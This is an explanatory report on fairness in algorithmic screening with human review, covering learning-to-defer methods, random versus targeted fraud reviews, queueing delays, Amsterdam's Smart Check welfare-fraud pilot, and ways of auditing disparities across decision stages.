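The algorithm achieved smaller racial gaps than two earlier methods when tested on COMPAS data with real people's predictions for 1,000 defendants. A second test used American income data and a simulated expert who was right about 85% of white people and 60% of everyone else. The algorithm kept the gaps in error rates within the chosen limits. But these limits apply to final decisions, not to who has to wait for them. The lender can cap the total number of applications officers see, but one group could still account for most of them.

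#### Deferral without knowing the group

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a method that needs group labels only for training. It trains a separate classifier for each group, such as men and women. Another network assigns each new image to one or more of these classifiers, a clinician, or both. When the software handled half the skin images, about 70% of the images sent to a single-sex classifier went to the one for the patient's sex. Across four collections of images, the method scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than the approach of Madras and colleagues on the 100-point measure that penalises gaps between groups.

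The clinicians in these tests were also simulated, and their mistakes were random. Real clinicians probably make more mistakes on difficult images, which are the ones a model tends to defer, so the benefit in a hospital could be smaller.

Newer methods are not necessarily fairer. Soen and colleagues note that their 2026 method has no explicit fairness constraint. They also warn that deferral patterns could leak demographic information about people such as loan applicants.

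#### Random selection

Choosing cases at random gives every group the same chance of a review, but it is an inefficient way to find fraud. The invented agency found 40 frauds in 120 targeted reviews, but would find only about six in 120 random ones.

A mixture of targeted and random reviews would miss fewer frauds. Suppose the agency used 90 reviews for targeted referrals, with the same mix of groups and the same hit rates as before, and 30 for a random sample of the remaining requests. It would find about 31 frauds, and group B's escalation rate would fall from 2 to about 1.7 times group A's. The random reviews would do little to narrow the gap, but they would help with measurement and retraining, as described earlier. However, about 29 genuine claimants would face a review although nothing in their requests looked suspicious.

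### Making the review quicker and fairer

Hiding the model's score from reviewers is easy, and the experiments described earlier suggest that it helps them judge independently. But a reviewer who doesn't know why the system escalated a case may overlook the problem or waste time searching for it. An agency could show reviewers the score after they record a provisional decision, though this would make each review longer.

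A deadline can shift the burden of delay from the claimant to the agency. For instance, if the agency hasn't decided within three days, it pays the claimant by default and finishes the review afterwards. Meta did the opposite in its second queue, where it removed posts that nobody had reviewed in time. In the invented agency, four out of five referrals from group B are genuine, so default payments would reach four genuine claimants for every fraudster. If each request is for £500, the expected loss to fraud is £100 per payment, before any recovery. An agency could test default payments on a random half of its referrals. Approving by default would be a bad rule for age checks, where a wrong approval is hard to undo. Fraudsters might also learn to apply when the queue is longest.

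People who fail an automated check also need another route that works equally well for every group. Suppose an identity check rejects 10% of genuine users in group A and 20% in group B. If 95% of the rejected users in group A succeed by another route, but only 80% in group B do, then 0.5% of group A and 4% of group B never get through. Group B's failure rate was twice group A's after the automated check, and is now eight times as high. Appointments, evening hours and help in other languages could narrow this gap. Offering every route from the start would spare people a failed attempt, but impostors would then choose the route that was easiest to cheat.

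#### Why a few more referrals can mean a much longer wait

Suppose one reviewer can decide an average of ten cases a day. If cases arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly, and the reviewer takes them in order, the standard queueing formula gives

average days to a decision = 1 / (daily capacity − daily referrals)

| Referrals per day | Capacity used | Average time to a decision |
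|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

Increasing referrals from 9 to 9.8 a day, a rise of 9%, makes the wait five times as long. It also widens the gap in average wait between groups, even if their escalation rates don't change. If the system escalates 10% of group A and 20% of group B, the average extra wait per person rises from 0.1 to 0.5 days in group A and from 0.2 to 1 day in group B.

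A small increase in review capacity can greatly shorten the wait. If simpler forms let the reviewer handle 11 cases a day, the five-day wait would drop to less than one. Adding random reviews without adding staff can lengthen the wait. With nine referrals a day, an extra 5% would nearly double it, to 1.8 days.

Shared queues are also faster. Ten reviewers sharing one queue, each working at 90% of capacity, would decide a case in about 0.17 days on average, because whoever is free takes the next one. An agency that sends speakers of a minority language to a lone specialist would therefore make them wait about six times as long as everyone else, even though the specialist is no busier than the other reviewers. Training a few more people in that language, or adding interpreters to the main team, would help more than telling the specialist to work faster.

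### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested some of these remedies on real welfare applications. Its caseworkers screen every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors per investigation and select people with less bias than its caseworkers did.

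Amsterdam gave journalists the code for Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm, and let them analyse the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the design. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including previous benefits and assets but not gender, nationality or age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score.

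The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label was also partly subjective.

#### Before the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found roughly the opposite bias, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

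Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. That share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. But this measure understated the disparity for innocent people, because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were innocent, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. An innocent non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one.

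To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy", counting each of those cases as 0.83 in the first group and 1.25 in the second gives both groups a weighted total of about 50. The city adjusted the remaining cases in the opposite direction, so they counted for more in the non-Western group and less in the Western group.

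The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project throughout. Its objections led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022, the council advised the city to end the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

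#### The live pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked each flag, another investigated if necessary, and a third made the final decision. Unlike DWP, the city showed staff which data had led to a flag, and relied on training and instructions to keep them from trusting the flag too much.

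Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed. The bias had also moved to other groups. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, is more positive. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article reports that caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, which would make a direct comparison impossible.

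Nobody has established what caused the reversal, but it may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of them and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about one percentage point lower for women to five points higher. The threshold was also probably too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. That could explain the extra flags, but not why they affected different groups.

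In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. By then, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

#### Two readings of the result

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thought the whole project was "fundamentally a bad idea". The city had followed almost every recommendation for responsible AI, including bias tests and outside advice, and still couldn't rule out discrimination. De Zwart also warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, no better off. Several city council members wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who could talk to residents.

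The project's supporters drew a different lesson from the pilot, which was small, uncovered problems early, and ended before the model could affect many people. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers the city itself had found to be biased. The city promised a report on their bias but repeatedly postponed it.

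A correction that worked on old applications didn't reliably work on new ones, so an agency shouldn't deploy a model based only on a test with old applications. But one short pilot with an uncertain result isn't enough to conclude that every such model will fail. Stopping the pilot was reasonable given what the city knew, though it would be easier to defend as a decision about fairness if the city had also tried to correct its caseworkers' bias.

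### Measuring every stage

An agency should count how many people from each group apply, get flagged, reach a reviewer, receive a refusal, appeal, and win their appeals. It should also record how long each stage takes. Small disparities can multiply across stages. If a model flags one group 1.5 times as often as another, reviewers send its flagged cases to investigators 1.2 times as often, and investigators refuse those cases 1.1 times as often, its members are about twice as likely to be refused through this process. An audit of the model alone would miss part of the problem, as the Dutch student grant checks showed.

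Few independent audits follow cases from start to finish. One that does, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), uses five years of real decisions by a public employment agency to examine disparities at each stage of recruitment, between groups and over time.

Privacy rules can keep outside auditors from seeing individual records. In Amsterdam, the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals for each group. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, but the auditors would have to trust the agency to run the tests correctly. Amsterdam couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences didn't change the overall findings.

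Each published rate should come with a confidence interval. Amsterdam would have needed about 3,500 women and 3,500 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the example above (11% against 9%). That is more than four times as many applicants as the pilot had. An agency that can't wait for that many applicants should at least report that its test could have missed a gap of this size.

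The random sample of automatic decisions also has to include enough people from each group. Suppose the agency can check 800 cases, and group B makes up 20% of the population. A simple random sample would include about 160 people from group B. If group B's error rate were 5%, the margin of error would be 3.4 percentage points. Checking 400 people from each group would reduce it to 2.1 points, but the agency would then have to weight the groups by their actual size when calculating an overall rate.

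### Finding a disparity without group data

An agency that doesn't know people's ethnicity can still look for unusual patterns in the data it has. Holstege and colleagues tested a clustering tool on the Dutch student grant data to see whether it would find the disparity that Algorithm Audit had already measured with official statistics.

The tool starts with everyone in a single cluster. It then repeatedly picks the cluster whose members' results vary most and splits it in two by grouping people with similar characteristics. In this case, a person's result is whether the formula rated them as high risk. The tool stops when further splits would make the clusters too small.

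An algorithm that searches long enough will find clusters that differ by chance. The researchers therefore built the clusters from 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also required stronger evidence because they tested several clusters at once.

For 2014, the tool divided 214,599 students into three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
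|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. An auditor with no data on origin would have had good reason to investigate it.

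However, the tool grouped students by education, age and distance from their parents, the same three characteristics that the formula used to score them, so it was bound to find something like the formula's high-risk groups. The link with migration background came from the official statistics, not from the clusters. Although the third cluster had the highest share of students with a non-European background, it contained only about 35% of all such students in the analysis.

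The researchers accept that the tool can't establish discrimination on its own. This test covered only the risk ratings, so it couldn't detect the much larger disparity that arose when officials chose whom to visit. Clustering would also miss a difference in how a model treats two ethnic groups if the recorded characteristics didn't reveal it. An agency that finds a suspicious cluster still has to learn who is in it, for example by asking a statistics office for group totals or by surveying a sample of the people in the cluster.
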